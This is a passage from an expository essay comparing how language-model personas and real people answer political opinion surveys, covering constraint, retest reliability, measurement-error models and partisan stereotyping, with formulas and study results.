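| Gemma, opinion-piece study | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma, federal spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, opinion-piece study | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Bang and colleagues write that, in Converse's terms, the simulated public answers "like a population of ideologues". Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were about 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among personas as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' answers as in people's. Two samples of real people differed from each other by no more than about 8% in how correlated their opinions were and 20% in how much variation party explained.

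The last row implies that GPT's personas were close to being party labels and little else. Party cannot explain more than all of the variation, so a multiple of 7.56 means that it explained at most 13% among the human respondents. The other figures in the row allow a rough estimate. If party explains a share b of the human variance, then stretching the gap by 2.23 and shrinking the spread within parties to 0.41 gives a simulated share of

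2.23²b / (2.23²b + 0.41²(1 − b))

If b is estimated at about 0.10, party accounted for about a tenth of the variation among people and 7.56 times as much, or about three quarters, among GPT's personas. Party alone would then produce a correlation of around 0.75 between two issues, leaving little for other factors to explain.

### How the questions were put

GPT's extreme result may be partly due to the procedure. GPT answered all 14 questions in a single call, so it could make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, while Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately. Converse describes a similar effect in people. A psychologist gave students a long questionnaire with logically related statements scattered through it. When the same students answered it again a week later, their answers contradicted one another less, apparently just because they had seen the statements together.

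On the other hand, survey respondents also answer questions in one sitting, so GPT's procedure was closer to the human one. Giving GPT the same personas and asking each question in a fresh conversation would settle this. Until someone does that, GPT's figure of 4.65 isn't good evidence that more capable models are more partisan.

For Qwen and Gemma, the procedure determines in advance how the covariance splits. The team read off the probability of each possible answer and drew one answer per question, so a persona's answer on climate could not influence its answer on taxes. Any correlation across issues must therefore come from differences between the persona descriptions. Role adoption predicts this pattern, but the design guarantees it whether or not the models adopt roles.

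The descriptions also contain more than a party. Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers so that each party's distribution on every question matched that of real party members, which removed the excess gap between parties. On the opinion-piece survey, the correlation across issue areas was still about twice the human level for Gemma and 1.21 times the human level for Qwen. This remaining excess was within parties, but it still came from labels in the descriptions, because one Democrat might be described as "strong" and "liberal" and another as neither. To look for consistency that the prompt did not supply, researchers would have to keep the whole description fixed. They could ask one persona several questions in each of many separate conversations and check whether those that begin with an unusually liberal answer go on to produce others.

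### Adding noise and adding individuality

Bang and colleagues tried three ways to keep personas from following the party line too closely. They raised the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are), told the model that real people hold mixed views, and gave each persona a life story. On its own, an instruction to be diverse lowered the correlation across issue areas by at most about 15%, and it made members of the same party even more alike.

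When the remedies lowered correlations to a human level, they often did so by making each persona inconsistent with itself. In the ten-day survey, Qwen's reliability under these methods was between 33% and 59% of the human figure. About 8% of people's answers crossed the midpoint of the scale between the two waves, compared with 15% to 18% of these personas' answers. The remedies only partly explain this inconsistency, since Qwen's plain personas reached only 52% of human reliability after the same adjustment to match party averages. Gemma's personas were more consistent, mostly at 85% or more of the human level.

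These comparisons need some care because people were retested after ten days, while the models' answers were compared without any such delay. People had time to forget their answers, read the news or change their minds. For Qwen and Gemma, the team used the answer probabilities to calculate how well two independent draws would agree, and for GPT it repeated an identical call. GPT's personas were at least as reliable as people on this test, so the instability isn't common to all models.

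The team's own solution was to give personas stable differences. Each persona received a level of interest in politics, priorities among six broad values such as tradition and security, and statements about particular issues, for example that its views on taxes were "noticeably more conservative" than those of most people who shared its politics. Following Converse, the team made personas with less interest in politics depart from their party more often. It assigned these traits at random, without fitting them to any respondent's answers. It then sharpened the models' probabilities so that each persona would usually repeat its answer. Finally, it adjusted the results to match totals, overall or for each party, from a separate half of each survey's respondents.

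With these additions, Qwen's correlation across issue areas on the opinion-piece survey fell to 1.10 times the human level, while reliability was 95% of the human level. To compare methods fairly, Bang and colleagues also set every type of persona to the same reliability, 90% of the human level, and measured how far its correlations were, as a set, from the human ones. Their personas had the smallest error in all six pairings of a model (Qwen or Gemma) with a survey. For Qwen on the opinion-piece survey, this error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two human samples. Adding hobbies and daily routines of similar length did not help, so the improvement did not come from longer prompts.

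With GPT, the new personas had a lower error than plain ones when the team adjusted only for overall totals (2.47 against 3.91), but a higher error when it also adjusted for party (2.22 against 1.91). When a persona included a stated departure in one issue area, GPT tended to apply it to every question in that area, which made the answers there too uniform.

In a smaller test that bears directly on commitment, the team told Qwen's personas how they departed from their party on climate, financial regulation and infrastructure, but said nothing about veterans' care or taxes. Those two subjects' correlations with other issues stayed at 1.53 times the human level, almost the same as for plain personas (1.55), and the gap between the parties on them did not shrink. When the prompt described all five subjects, the ratio fell to 1.21. So telling a persona how it departed from its party on some issues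 did not make it more independent on the others.

### Ideological, idiosyncratic and inattentive respondents

A correlation across a whole population cannot show which respondents have coherent views. A person who mixes liberal and conservative answers might be a real moderate, might hold an unusual combination of firm opinions, or might be clicking at random. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, built a statistical model to tell these cases apart. The model calculates how likely a respondent's answers would be if they came from each type of person.

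- For an ideological respondent, the probability of a given answer is Λ(β(x − α)). Here x is the person's position on a scale from liberal to conservative, α is the point on the scale where the question divides people, and β is how sharply it divides them. The logistic function Λ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.
- For an idiosyncratic respondent, each question has its own probability, λ, which is the same for everyone of this type and does not depend on any position on the scale.
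- For an inattentive respondent, the probability is always one half.

Multiplying the probabilities of all of a person's answers gives how likely those answers are under each type. The method is reliable only with at least 20 questions per person. Fowler and colleagues applied it to 285,485 respondents in American surveys from 2010 to 2018 and estimated that 72.8% were ideological, 20.7% idiosyncratic and 6.5% inattentive.

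The first figure is compatible with Converse's 2.5%. Converse counted people who used an abstract standard when talking about politics, while Fowler and colleagues counted people whose answers a single scale summarizes best. Their ideological group includes many moderates, and they doubt that anyone answers a policy question by first recalling where they stand on a scale.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, argue in reply that the method overstates how many people fit the scale. It treats respondents as ideological unless they answer at random or belong to a single cluster with distinctive views. The formula for idiosyncratic respondents averages their views together. If half of them want higher taxes and a ban on abortion, and the other half want the reverse, their average support for each policy is one half, which makes people with firm opinions look the same as people answering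 at random. The 72.8% is therefore probably too high, though Broockman and Lauderdale don't give a replacement figure.

The method would, with high confidence, class a persona that always gave the conservative answer as ideological. The published results include 14 questions from 2016 to 2018, with the proportion of each group giving the conservative answer. If we treat those proportions as probabilities and multiply them, 14 conservative answers are about 170 times as likely from the most conservative third of ideological respondents as from an inattentive respondent, and about 2,400 times as likely as from an idiosyncratic one.

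Like other checks of consistency, though, this one could not show whether the model held those views or was playing a part. If it was playing a conservative, the imitation would be poor, since only 27% of the most conservative third wanted to make abortion illegal and only 24% gave the conservative answer on police body cameras.

### Consistency without commitment

A respondent with firm opinions should resist contrary cues, but the highly consistent personas were swayed far more than real people. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read a news-style item about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before rating federal spending. Among real people, an item shifted opinion on its own subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift was 0.64 for Qwen's plain personas and 0.45 for Gemma's. Adding stable individual traits reduced it to between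 0.39 and 0.48 for Qwen and about 0.31 to 0.38 for Gemma, still at least three times the human response.

Personas that followed their party more closely than people do were also easier to sway with a short news item. This makes sense because the news item is as much a part of the prompt as the party label. The result shows that opinions can fit together closely across issues and still be easy to change. It doesn't prove that the model is role-playing, because a real but weakly held opinion would also change.

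Constraint is doubtful evidence of conviction in people too. Coppock and Green (2022) studied politically elite respondents whose opinions fitted together at a given time (static constraint), but found that changing their opinion on one issue did not change their opinions on related ones (dynamic constraint). A further experiment suggested that elites may be consistent partly because others are more likely to criticize them when they aren't. Such pressure could keep a politician's opinions in line without any deeper principle connecting them.

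People can have settled opinions even when constraint is weak. In the opinion-piece survey, the correlation between people's answers ten days apart was 0.75 for independents, who have no party line to follow, and 0.65 for strong partisans.

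## Whether the same answer comes back

Retest correlations of 0.65 and 0.75 over ten days are high by the standards of the survey that first established unstable opinions as a research problem. Between 1956 and 1960, Converse and his colleagues asked the same Americans the same questions about every two years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have repeated their position. Nobody interviewed them twice, so he inferred the figure from how closely their survey answers matched their votes.

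Party loyalty was far more stable than opinion on any issue. Converse found this ironic, because a party is supposed to be a means of getting policies, so one would expect people's policy views to be more stable than their party loyalty. The least stable answers were on the survey's most ideological question, whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power.

The first interview predicted people's answers in the third just as accurately as the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers in the third interview should have been closer to those in the second than to those in the first.

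Converse concluded that the public contains a hard core whose opinions on an issue never change and others who answer at random. He called this the "black and white" model, and it fitted the data on the housing and power question almost perfectly. He had chosen that question because few people would have thought about it and little in the news would have changed the minds of those who had. It fitted other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. Hill (2001), in *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, later added such a group to the model.

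The model assumes that a share s of people hold firm and everyone else answers at random, with even odds for each side. The proportion on the same side twice is then s + (1 − s)/2. If that proportion is 13 in 20, or 0.65, then s = 0.30, so about 70% of the public would have no opinion at all on a typical issue.

### Noisy people or noisy questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions. On this view, most people have settled opinions but must fit them to loosely worded statements and a few answer categories, which they do differently from one interview to the next.

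Achen's view can also explain agreement in 13 of 20 cases. If everyone has a firm position and reports it correctly with probability q, a person's two answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.65 when q is 0.77. The same agreement rate could therefore mean that 30% of people have opinions and report them perfectly, or that everyone has an opinion and reports it correctly about three times in four.

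A third interview doesn't help to choose between these accounts. Converse's model predicts that 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%, of people will give the same answer all three times. Achen's predicts 0.77³ + 0.23³, which is also 47.5% if q isn't rounded. When a yes-or-no question divides the public evenly, they also agree on every other pattern of three answers. A fourth interview would separate them only slightly, with 39% of people giving the same answer every time under Converse's account and 36% under Achen's. The near-perfect fit that impressed Converse is therefore weak evidence against Achen.

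Looking at who gives unstable answers provides better evidence. Converse had anticipated the objection that the questions were bad. He found that people who raised a particular controversy, such as civil rights, without being asked gave answers on it that were nearly as stable as party loyalty. The same question evidently worked well for people who cared about the subject. Achen, however, found that the amount of error differed only slightly between kinds of people, which is hard to reconcile with a public split between firm believers and people who answer at random. Both findings could be right if interest in a specific issue matters more than a person's general characteristics.

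The dispute also affects what the low correlations between different issues mean. Random error in two sets of answers weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = correlation between the underlying opinions × √(reliability of the first question × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between respondents. If each of Converse's domestic questions had a reliability of 0.44 for the public, their average correlation of 0.23 would imply one of 0.23/0.44, or 0.52, between the underlying opinions, close to the 0.53 for candidates for Congress. Most of the gap between the two groups would then be noise. (Candidates' answers contain noise too, so some gap would remain. Achen also points out that Converse had to rewrite the questions for the candidates, who found the simple wording hard to answer.)

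Random error in people's answers could also explain part of the unusual consistency that Bang and colleagues found in simulated respondents. If personas answered without error and people's answers had a reliability of 0.66, the personas' correlations would be about 1.5 times as high as the human ones, even if the underlying opinions were equally consistent. Bang and colleagues found a much larger ratio, 4.65, for GPT-6.1 Sol.

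### Averaging many answers

If the errors in different answers are independent, they tend to cancel out when a researcher averages them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k questions that measure the same thing, where ρ is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, ten questions give a reliability of 4/4.6, or 0.87. Five questions already give 0.77, and going from ten to twenty adds only 0.06.

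In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) applied this idea to American election surveys. When they averaged many questions on a broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy or moral issues, people's positions were well structured and stable over time. Stability rose steadily with the number of questions and could approach that of party loyalty.

This is strong evidence that most people are not answering at random, since random answers would not produce stable averages, but it is weaker evidence that they have an opinion on each question. A woman with a vague feeling that government should do more might answer every specific question partly by guessing, and her average over twenty questions would still be nearly the same two years later. Converse could accept that she has a general leaning and still deny that she has a view on who should own the power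 stations.

### Separating noise from change

Averaging needs many questions. A method published by the sociologist David Heise in 1969 needs only one, asked in three interviews. It relies on the fact that noise lowers all three retest correlations by the same factor, while real change builds up over time and so lowers the correlation between the first and third interviews further. If r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃ are the correlations between interviews, then

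reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

stability from first to third = r₁₃² / (r₁₂ × r₂₃)

Correlations of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36 give a reliability of 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, and a stability of 0.81. The underlying opinions have mostly stayed the same, even though the raw correlation of 0.36 makes it look as though most people's opinions have changed.

A question can also be reliable even when the thing it measures changes a lot. In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera reports on 74 adults who took a family planning test before a training course, just after it, and six months later. The test's reliability was 0.98, but the stability between the first and last tests was only about 0.3, because the course had changed how much different people knew.

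When all three correlations are equal, as Converse's roughly were, this formula gives a stability of exactly 1 and treats every inconsistency as noise. Converse concluded from his data that most people had no opinion. The same data, put through the formula, imply that their opinions never changed, because the formula assumes that everyone has an opinion to measure.

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, used Heise's method to estimate the reliability of 265 items from the General Social Survey, with interviews in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts about people's lives and 0.66 for attitudes. Questions on abortion and adults' sexual behaviour scored between 0.76 and 0.90, about as high as people's reports of their own education and occupation, so people do not seem to be guessing when they answer questions about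 abortion. The median for beliefs about race was 0.49.

But the method can produce impossible estimates, such as a reliability of 10 for one item in the survey, when the maximum is 1. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, and that small departures from the method's assumptions can bias them heavily. The riskiest assumption is that a person's first opinion affects the third only through the second. If someone really changes their mind and later changes it back, this assumption fails, and the method counts the temporary change as noise.

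### Answers put together on the spot

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that much of the supposed noise consists of temporary changes like these. In the interviews they cite, held six months apart in 1980, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer twice on relations with Russia or the level of government services, and about 30% would have done so by chance. They think Converse was wrong to treat people who change their answers as having no opinions. They also complain that "measurement error", which makes up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical question, is little more than another name for unexplained variation.

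Their alternative has three axioms. First, most people hold conflicting considerations, or reasons for favouring one side or the other, on most issues. Second, people answer a question by averaging the considerations that happen to be in mind. Third, which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but those a person has thought about recently are more likely to.

One of Zaller and Feldman's respondents, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. On Zaller and Feldman's account the teacher meant both answers, whereas Converse's model would treat the teacher as having no opinion and Achen's would treat one of the answers as a mistake.

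Zaller and Feldman's evidence comes from a 1987 pilot study that interviewed 457 people and then 360 of them again a month later. Interviewers asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans, and had people say what came to mind. Among people who did this just after answering, between 36% and 48% showed some conflict or ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among those asked to stop and think before they answered, about 75% did. The thoughts people reported after answering correlated strongly with their answers, at around 0.7 or more, though people may think up reasons to justify an answer they have already given. When people reported their thoughts first, the correlation was about 0.4. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that drop to errors in recording the answers.

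Their theory, that people answer from whatever is in mind, has a clear advantage in explaining why earlier questions change later answers. People express less interest in politics just after an interviewer has asked them about obscure issues, and their views on abortion shift depending on whether the preceding questions concern religion or women's rights. If people instead reported a fixed opinion with random error, the order of the questions shouldn't matter.

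### What repetition measures in a model

A language model's weights do not change between two interviews with the same prompt, and the first answer has no effect on the second unless it is still in the conversation. The two answers are separate draws from the same set of probabilities. With three rounds of identical prompts, the three correlations between rounds will therefore be equal, apart from chance, and Heise's formula will give perfect stability for any model under any persona.

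The remaining variation is sampling noise, which the researcher can raise or lower with the temperature setting. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a conservative persona has a 60% chance of agreeing with a statement and a 40% chance of disagreeing. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the ratio of these probabilities to the tenth power, from 1.5 to about 58, so the persona agrees 98% of the time. At zero it would always agree. Retest agreement therefore goes from mediocre to perfect, although the model's underlying preference for agreeing with the statement is as slight as before.

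We should therefore expect high retest agreement from a standing ideology, a well-played role, and many things that are neither. For example, the OLMo model that nearly always chose Case 2 would have had very high retest agreement.

Zaller and Feldman think the considerations a person has in mind vary between interviews. The teacher was thinking about schools in May and the size of government in June. Identical prompts also hold these considerations constant, because a persona prompt gives the model the same one, the political label, every time.

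### Moral robustness and moral susceptibility

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated and how much they vary when the persona changes. The study used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions covering care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals and conservatives answer it differently on average. Fifteen models answered each question ten times as each of 100 personas, on a scale from 0 to 5 and at a temperature of 0.1, which gave 30,000 answers per model.

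For persona p and question q, let σ(p,q) be the standard deviation of the repeated ratings and μ(p,q) their average. Moral robustness is

R = 1 / (average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions)

For moral susceptibility, they first take the standard deviation of μ(p,q) across the personas, one question at a time, and call it τ(q). Then

S = average of τ(q) over all questions

R is one divided by the noise within a persona, so R times S is the spread between personas divided by that noise.

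| Model | Robustness (R) | Noise in rating points (1/R) | Susceptibility (S) | R × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 2 |

Robustness varied by a factor of 33 across the 15 models and susceptibility by a factor of 1.6. The first ratio makes small differences look large because it comes from dividing by numbers close to zero. DeepSeek V3, the least robust model, was still fairly steady. Its standard deviation of 0.31 would result if nine of ten ratings were identical and the tenth was one point off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely steady. Its score would result if 33 of every 34 combinations of persona and question gave ten identical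 ratings and the other had a single rating one point off.

If we treat the personas as respondents, DeepSeek V3's figures give a rough reliability of 0.70²/(0.70² + 0.31²), or about 0.84. Hout and Hastings found 0.66 for a typical attitude question put to people, so the noisiest model in the group scored higher on reliability than the American public. A low temperature and personas that differ from one another were enough to produce that score.

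The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03 (taking robustness on a logarithmic scale). Their formulas don't link them, because robustness depends on how much a model's ratings vary under the same persona, and susceptibility on how far its average rating moves when the persona changes. A model that always answers 1 as one character and 5 as another is high on both, while a model that always answers 3 as every character is equally robust but not susceptible at all. With only 15 models, the estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. On questions about purity alone it was −0.49, so more robust models tended to be less susceptible, though this could also be chance.

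Costa and colleagues suggest that robustness comes mainly from post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, and that susceptibility comes mainly from the earlier learning. They reason that a model's family, meaning the company's product line, accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness but has no clear effect on susceptibility. This evidence is thin because models in one family usually share training text as well as post-training methods, and similarities between them could come from either stage. Family also accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which isn't statistically significant with only 15 models but is too large to treat as no effect.

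Susceptibility is the better of the two measures for judging whether a model has a standing ideology. A model with firm moral views should give similar answers whichever character it plays, and none of the 15 models did. With one persona, the models averaged 4.58 on authority and 4.40 on purity, compared with 2.55 and 1.95 without a persona. This looks like role-play, but the personas came from a general collection of character descriptions rather than political labels, so the results don't show how much of the change was between left and right.

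### Separating the persona from the wording

Costa and colleagues always asked a given question in the same words. If a persona's answers depend on those words, repeating the question will not reveal it. A simple model of an answer makes the problem visible:

answer = μ + persona + wording + (persona × wording) + error

Here μ is the model's average answer over all personas and wordings. The persona term is how far a persona's answers differ on average from μ, and the wording term is how far a phrasing shifts every persona's answers in the same direction. The persona × wording interaction covers phrasings that affect personas differently. For instance, "cut welfare" might move a conservative persona towards agreement and a progressive one away from it, while "reduce help for poor families" might bring their answers closer together. The error is the random variation in answers to identical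 prompts.

Let P, I and E be the variances of the persona term, the interaction and the error. If every persona gets the same wording, the wording term shifts all of them equally and drops out of the correlations. The correlation between two rounds of answers across personas is then

same wording repeated: (P + I) / (P + I + E)

new wording in the second round: P / (P + I + E)

In the invented figures below, both models have a persona variance of 50 and the same total variance. Most of the remaining variance is interaction in model A and error in model B.

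| | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona variance (P) | 50 | 50 |
| Interaction variance (I) | 30 | 5 |
| Error variance (E) | 10 | 35 |
| Correlation, same wording repeated | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Correlation, new wording | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Reliability of an average over ten repeats of one wording | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Reliability of an average over ten wordings, one answer each | 0.93 | 0.93 |

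Model A looks far more reliable than model B when the prompts are identical, but the two are equally reliable when the wording changes. Averaging ten repeats of the same question does little for model A, because repetition reduces only the error, and model A's unreliability comes mainly from the interaction. Averaging over ten different wordings reduces both and gives a reliability of 0.93, which is what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts for ten questions with a reliability of 0.56 each. A researcher who can collect ten answers from a persona should therefore use ten different wordings rather than repeat one.

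Like constraint, these correlations don't capture any leaning that all the personas share, which would be part of μ. μ is easy to estimate precisely, but calling it left or right requires some idea of a neutral answer. A very strong ideology would also make P small, because the personas would hardly differ.

Researchers can add further terms for anything else they vary. The order of the answer options is the most basic, because a preference that reverses when the options swap places reflects neither ideology nor a role. Varying the earlier conversation tests for something closer to what Zaller and Feldman describe in people. If a few questions about poverty make a conservative persona favour welfare, the persona label was only one of several considerations behind the answer. But only changing the persona directly tests role adoption against ideology.

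### Evidence on wording and order

Each existing experiment covers only part of the model. Oh and Demberg showed that wording and order matter, but they tested language models without personas, so their result doesn't show whether these effects differ between conservative and progressive personas. Kim and colleagues used political personas but only one phrasing, so their distance of 0.48 for GPT-4o combines the persona effect with any interaction between persona and phrasing.

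The amount of interaction could make a real difference to that finding. As an illustration, if the squared distance split between persona and interaction in the same proportion as in model A, the part that would carry over to a new wording would be 0.48 × √(50/80), or 0.38, which is still a substantial effect. If interaction made up three quarters of the squared distance, only 0.24 would carry over.

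*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same gap. It tested two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, on 31 questions from the World Values Survey. Each persona copied a real American's age, gender, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity, but not their politics. Using a persona rather than none made very little difference on most questions and a lot on a few. Overall, personas didn't clearly bring the answers closer to those of the real respondents, and they often made them worse.

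So the size of a model's persona effect depends on the question, and a study that happens to pick one of the sensitive questions will find a large effect. The driverless-car results show a similar pattern, with only social status standing out. Taday Morocho and colleagues collected one answer per respondent and question, at a temperature of 0.3, and they note that they did not measure how the answers vary across repeated runs or paraphrases. The persona may therefore matter a great deal on their sensitive questions, or it may matter only when the questions are phrased that way.

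Changes between versions of a model may be larger than any of this. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite work by Bisbee and others which found that simulated survey answers changed with the design of the prompt and with updates to the model. For example, Ahmad and Takemoto's two versions of Gemini had opposite preferences when neither was given a persona. A leaning that disappears with an update may have been a real disposition of the earlier version, but it is little evidence about the next one. The gap between a conservative and a progressive persona could well be more durable, because successive versions learn from much the same writing about what conservatives and progressives believe. If that gap survived an update that reversed the answers the model gives without a persona, that would be good evidence that the gap comes from knowledge of the two characters and not from the model's own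 leaning.

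## Real partisans and imagined partisans

If a persona's answers come from what a model has learned about conservatives and progressives, they should contain the kinds of mistakes people make when they imagine them. Psychologists have measured those mistakes with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Costa and colleagues also gave to personas. People answered it both for themselves and as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would.

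### Five moral concerns

The questionnaire comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people build their moral views on a few intuitive concerns. Psychologists call care (preventing harm) and fairness the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. In the United States, liberals tend to score higher on the individualizing foundations and conservatives on the binding ones. The questions don't mention parties or candidates, but according to *Seeing beyond political affiliations*, people's moral foundations predict how they vote and what they think about issues such as same-sex marriage and stem-cell research.

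In half of the questionnaire, people rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone did something disgusting" are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. In the other half, they rate how far they agree with statements such as "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself". Both halves use a scale from 0 to 5.

Liberals and conservatives differ only in degree. In the main study described below, liberals rated the relevance of harm at 4.00 on average and conservatives at 3.43. Conservatives still rated harm as the most relevant of the five concerns, ahead of fairness (3.11) and purity (3.02).

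### Playing a typical partisan

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, studied 2,212 Americans who visited a psychology research website. Of these, 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. Each half of the questionnaire had three versions, in which people answered as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Each participant completed four of these six versions, chosen at random. The instructions for the imagined versions resemble a persona prompt, because participants had to answer every question as a typical liberal or conservative would and not give their own answers.

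People got the direction of every difference right but exaggerated its size. Real liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 0.57 points, while the imagined ones differed by 1.41. People at the two ends of the political scale differed by 0.98, so the "typical" partisans people imagined were further apart than real extremists. (Averaging the ten gaps in the study's main table gives 0.68, 1.34 and 1.00 instead.) The imagined gap was therefore between two and two and a half times the real one.

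The largest errors were about conservatives' compassion. People playing a typical conservative rated the relevance of harm at 2.46, a full point lower than real conservatives did. Even extreme conservatives averaged 3.23.

Liberals exaggerated most, imagining a gap of 1.78 points on the relevance of harm when the real gap was 0.57. Conservatives also underestimated their own side's concern for harm and fairness, and liberals overestimated theirs, so belonging to a group evidently doesn't stop people from caricaturing it. Moderates exaggerated too, by about 45% on average, although they had no side to defend. Partisan hostility may make exaggeration worse, but people exaggerate without it, so a model could do the same without having a political side.

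The sample was mostly young, female and liberal. Graham and colleagues checked their results against a random telephone survey of 1,001 Americans who had answered a shorter version of the questionnaire. The imagined partisans were exaggerated compared with those answers too.

The experiment suggests a way to test whether a model is role-playing. Real conservatives and people playing conservatives give measurably different answers, so if a model's conservative persona answers more like the people playing conservatives, the model is probably playing a role too. The evidence is stronger if the persona's answers are more extreme than even those of extreme partisans, because a sincere conservative could simply be more conservative than average. But a close match to real conservatives wouldn't show that a model has conservative views, because a very good actor would match them too.

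### A formula for exaggeration

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, measured exaggeration with a formula from economists' work on stereotypes. The idea is that people overrate whatever sets a group apart. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but under 2% of the world's population does, so people think of the Irish as red-haired. The formula is

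predicted mean of a group = (1 + γ) × its true mean − γ × the other group's true mean

Suppose Republicans really average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. With γ = 0.5, the prediction for Republicans is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3, or 6, and the prediction for Democrats is 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5, or 2. The predicted gap is 4, twice the real gap of 2. In general, if γ is the same for both groups, the predicted gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one. If γ is zero, the prediction is accurate, and if it is negative, the prediction makes the group look more like its opponents than it really is.

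The formula can also be applied to people playing partisans. The ten gaps in Graham and colleagues' table roughly double when people imagine them, which gives a γ of just under 0.5. Adding up the errors for each group and dividing by the total real gap gives a γ of about 0.8 for imagined conservatives but only 0.1 for imagined liberals. Liberals made up more than half of the sample and exaggerated most, which probably explains some of this difference.

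### Where models place the parties

Jeoung and colleagues asked six models where the Republican and Democratic parties stand on ten questions from the American National Election Studies, and how the parties' members would answer the moral questionnaire. They asked each question 20 times and compared the average answer with those of real Republicans and Democrats. They did not give the models personas, so the results reflect the models' assumptions about the parties, which the models would draw on when playing a persona. The table gives the average γ for Republicans.

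| | Election-survey questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| People guessing | 0.44 | not available |

On the election questions, every model exaggerated the parties' positions more than people did. One question asked for a position between government health insurance (1) and private insurance (7). Real Republicans averaged 4.9 and real Democrats 3.1. People who guessed where the parties stood were close, at 5.1 and 2.9, while GPT-3.5 put them at 6.9 and 2.3.

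These averages are rough because γ divides by the real gap between the parties, so γ becomes very large when the parties hardly differ. On women's rights, the parties were only 0.27 points apart, and people's γ was 3.26. Without that question, the human average falls from 0.44 to about 0.13, so the contrast between models and people is greater than it appears in the table.

Some of the models' apparent exaggeration may come from old data. The survey file runs from 1948 to 2020, and nearly 40,000 partisans answered one of the ten questions, far more than one election survey would interview, so the "real" averages include many people from decades when the parties were less sorted. Survey respondents were also guessing about the parties of their own time, while a model asked about "the Republican Party" presumably describes the recent one.

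On the scale from liberal to conservative, the parties are 1.65 points apart in the pooled data, and GPT-3.5 placed them 3.58 apart, 2.2 times as far. By 2008, according to Abramowitz's figures, Democratic and Republican voters were 2.2 points apart, which would reduce the ratio to 1.6. So GPT-3.5 still exaggerated the gap, but by less than the comparison with the pooled data implies.

The question is also about the party, while the real answers come from its supporters. Candidates and activists are better sorted than ordinary voters, so a party may be more extreme than its average supporter. But that can't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did, since people answered the same question.

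Jeoung and colleagues had no human guesses to compare with the models' answers on the moral questions, but Graham and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. If we calculate γ for imagined conservatives separately for each part of the questionnaire and then average, as Jeoung and colleagues do, the result is about 1.1, higher than for any of the six models. The two studies used different samples, and Graham and colleagues asked about conservatives rather than Republicans. Still, models seem to stereotype partisans more than people do on policy questions but not on moral ones.

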